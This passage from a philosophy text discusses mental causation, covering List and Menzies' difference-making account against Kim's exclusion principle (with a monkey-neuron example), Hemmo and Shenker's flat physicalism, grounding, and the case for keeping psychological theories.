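The fourth step is the "exclusion principle", which Kim treats as true because of what "cause" means. List and Menzies deny this, using an example from the philosopher James Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing have the same average. So a monkey could have the same intention with a different sequence of firing.

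For List and Menzies, a cause has to make a difference to its effect. F causes G if both of these are true:

F is present □→ G is present

F is absent □→ G is absent

"A □→ B" means that if A were so, B would be so, judged by the possible situations most like the actual one. The conditions rule out causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 milligrams. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. Taking exactly 150 milligrams was sufficient for the cure but did not make the difference, since the patient would also have recovered after taking 200 milligrams instead.

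Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, its neurons fire in pattern N₁, and it reaches. With a slightly different pattern, N₂, it would have had the same intention and still have reached. Without the intention, it would have stayed still. The intention meets both conditions. N₁ meets only the first, because without N₁, N₂ would probably have occurred and the monkey would have reached anyway. The intention is therefore a cause of the reach and N₁ is not, even though N₁ was sufficient for it. List and Menzies call this "downwards exclusion".

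The result depends on N₂. Assume throughout that a change from N₁ to N₂ is a smaller departure from what actually happened than losing the intention:

| Would the monkey reach with N₂? | Could N₂ just as easily have occurred? | What causes the reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The intention only |
| No | Yes | N₁ only |
| No | No | Both |

In the second case, the intention fails the first condition, because a monkey with the same intention could easily have had N₂ and stayed still. In the third, N₂ is too remote to count when we ask what would happen if the intention were present, but it would have occurred if N₁ had been absent, so the intention and N₁ each meet both conditions. Whether a brain state excludes a mental cause therefore varies from one system to another, and the meaning of "cause" does not settle it. Kroedel (2019) likewise argues in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*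 that if non-reductive physicalism is true, mental causes have physical effects, because making a difference is enough for causation.

Kim means a stronger kind of causation, in which a cause produces its effect. List and Menzies reply that he has not explained what production is. If producing an effect only means being sufficient for it, the condition is too easy to satisfy. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but makes no difference to whether he does. Kim could reasonably say that the pill does not produce this outcome either, so the example does not show that the stronger notion is empty.

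Others doubt that the difference-making account achieves what List and Menzies want. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections and develops an alternative, and *Mental causation and exclusion* argues that the account does not help with mental causation. The monkey example suggests one problem. The average firing rate is a physical property, and if it changes whenever the intention does, it meets both conditions just as the intention does. So the account favours coarse descriptions over overly detailed ones, but not mental descriptions over physical ones. A non-reductive physicalist can accept this, since the intention is still a cause, but would need a separate reason to deny that the intention is the average firing rate.

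### Two ways to be idle

A mental theory is empirically idle if physics makes it dispensable, and a mental state is causally idle if it has no effects. Inferring either kind of idleness from the other requires a further premise.

In the monkey's case, the difference between a monkey that intends to reach and one that doesn't can be described in physical terms, because their neurons fire differently. The theory of intentions may therefore be dispensable, but the intention can still make a difference to what the monkey does. To conclude that the intention does nothing, one would have to add the exclusion principle or something like it.

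Conversely, a theory can be indispensable even if the things it describes cause nothing. A fall in a barometer does not cause a storm, but villagers with no other way to forecast the weather would lose predictions if they ignored it. Suppose pains likewise only accompany the nerve activity that makes people cry out. Before anyone could measure that activity, people would have needed a theory of pain to distinguish a silent man in pain from a silent man who was not in pain. To conclude that the theory is dispensable, one must also assume that physicists can detect whatever the pains accompany.

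### Flat physicalism

Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker think that nobody can consistently accept both physicalism and real multiple realization. In *Flat Physicalism* (2022), they base their theory on statistical mechanics. On this theory, everything that exists at a given moment belongs to the world's "microstate", its complete physical state, which in classical mechanics consists of the exact position and velocity of every particle. An "aspect" of a microstate is whatever a partial description of it captures, such as the volume of a gas. Two gases with different microstates can share an aspect, and Hemmo and Shenker hold that every kind in every science, including pain, is an aspect that different microstates share.

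Suppose that microstates A, B and C, in a human, an octopus and a Martian, are all pains. Hemmo and Shenker ask what makes them pains:

1. If A, B and C share a relevant physical aspect, pain is that aspect, so it is a single physical kind.
2. If they share no such aspect but all have the same effect on something else, such as a measuring device, then the larger systems that include the device share one. The kind is again physical.
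3. If they have only a list in common, the list is either physical or not. If it is physical, it belongs to a larger physical system, as the device did.
4. If the list is not physical, then something non-physical makes each of these states a pain.

Hemmo and Shenker call the last possibility "token dualism", because every pain would then involve a non-physical fact. They use the larger system to explain why several different physical quantities might all count as temperature, because a thermometer could respond to each in the same way. But they do not think an observer can do the same for pain, since nobody is in pain merely because someone else classifies them that way. They conclude that if physicalism is true, all pains must share some aspect of the brain, or of whatever else in the physical world is relevant to having a mind.

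Some philosophers find evidence of multiple realization within a single person, when one part of the brain takes over from another after an injury. In *Does neuroplasticity support the hypothesis of multiple realizability*, Maimon and Hemmo reply that such recoveries depend on mechanisms already present in the brain.

Hemmo and Shenker still expect psychologists to work independently of physicists. People are sensitive to only some aspects of the world, and they learn which by experience. Psychologists can therefore look for regularities in what people feel and do without knowing which physical aspects they are tracking.

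A non-reductive physicalist can answer that the argument depends on a very broad notion of a physical aspect. Hemmo and Shenker count every mathematical function of a microstate as describing one. If mental states depend on physical states, the rule *f*, which takes a microstate and gives "pain" or "no pain", is such a function. All pains then share a physical aspect, however different they are, and no non-physical list is needed. Fodor denied only that what pains share appears in the laws of physics, and he explicitly allowed that different neural events could be alike in their effects on behaviour.

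Hemmo and Shenker recognize part of the difficulty. They note that if states always have some aspect in common, multiple realization is impossible by definition, so they consider only relevant aspects. Their argument therefore needs a test of relevance that excludes the features Fodor had in mind. Without one, they and Fodor disagree mainly about what to call a physical kind, and Fodor's position does not commit him to dualism.

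Someone might still ask why the states that *f* classifies as pains are pains. One answer is that physical facts "ground" mental facts, which means that they explain and guarantee them without being identical with them. Grounding allows for many realizers, just as one ball can be red because it is scarlet and another because it is crimson. The Blog of the APA's *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* objects that this does not explain why a particular brain state grounds pain. Explaining that would require a physicalist to identify pain with something physical or define it in acceptable terms, which the appeal to grounding was meant to avoid. The objection is strongest for how pain feels. It matters less for intentions and beliefs if, as functionalists think, these can be defined by what they do.

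### What is left for mental theories to do

Gyenis's definition relies on a sorting of regions, which shows which situations a theory distinguishes. Non-reductive physicalists should say that mental theories are valuable for how they group situations together. The four rooms with the woman, the lizard, the Martian and the second woman can be grouped in fifteen ways, and psychology uses one of them. The physical sorting is compatible with all fifteen and gives no reason to prefer any of them. A physicist could work out what each creature will do, but would still need a reason to treat the first three as cases of the same thing.

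The non-reductive physicalist must claim that there is a reason to keep mental theories that lies in the world and not just in our limited ability to calculate. Fodor makes this claim when he says that we would need psychology even if brains were on the outside of our heads, where everyone could see them. To support it, the non-reductive physicalist needs generalizations that hold across creatures with different brains, and mental causes that make a difference however they are realized. Dennett's real patterns would also support it, but only if some of them include creatures of very different kinds.

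This can turn out to be wrong. If what psychologists learn about pain in mammals rarely holds for octopuses, Kim's separate theories would divide the subject better. If it usually holds because all their nervous systems share one mechanism, pain may be that mechanism, and reductive physicalism would then be right about pain. Physics could make psychology dispensable in either case.
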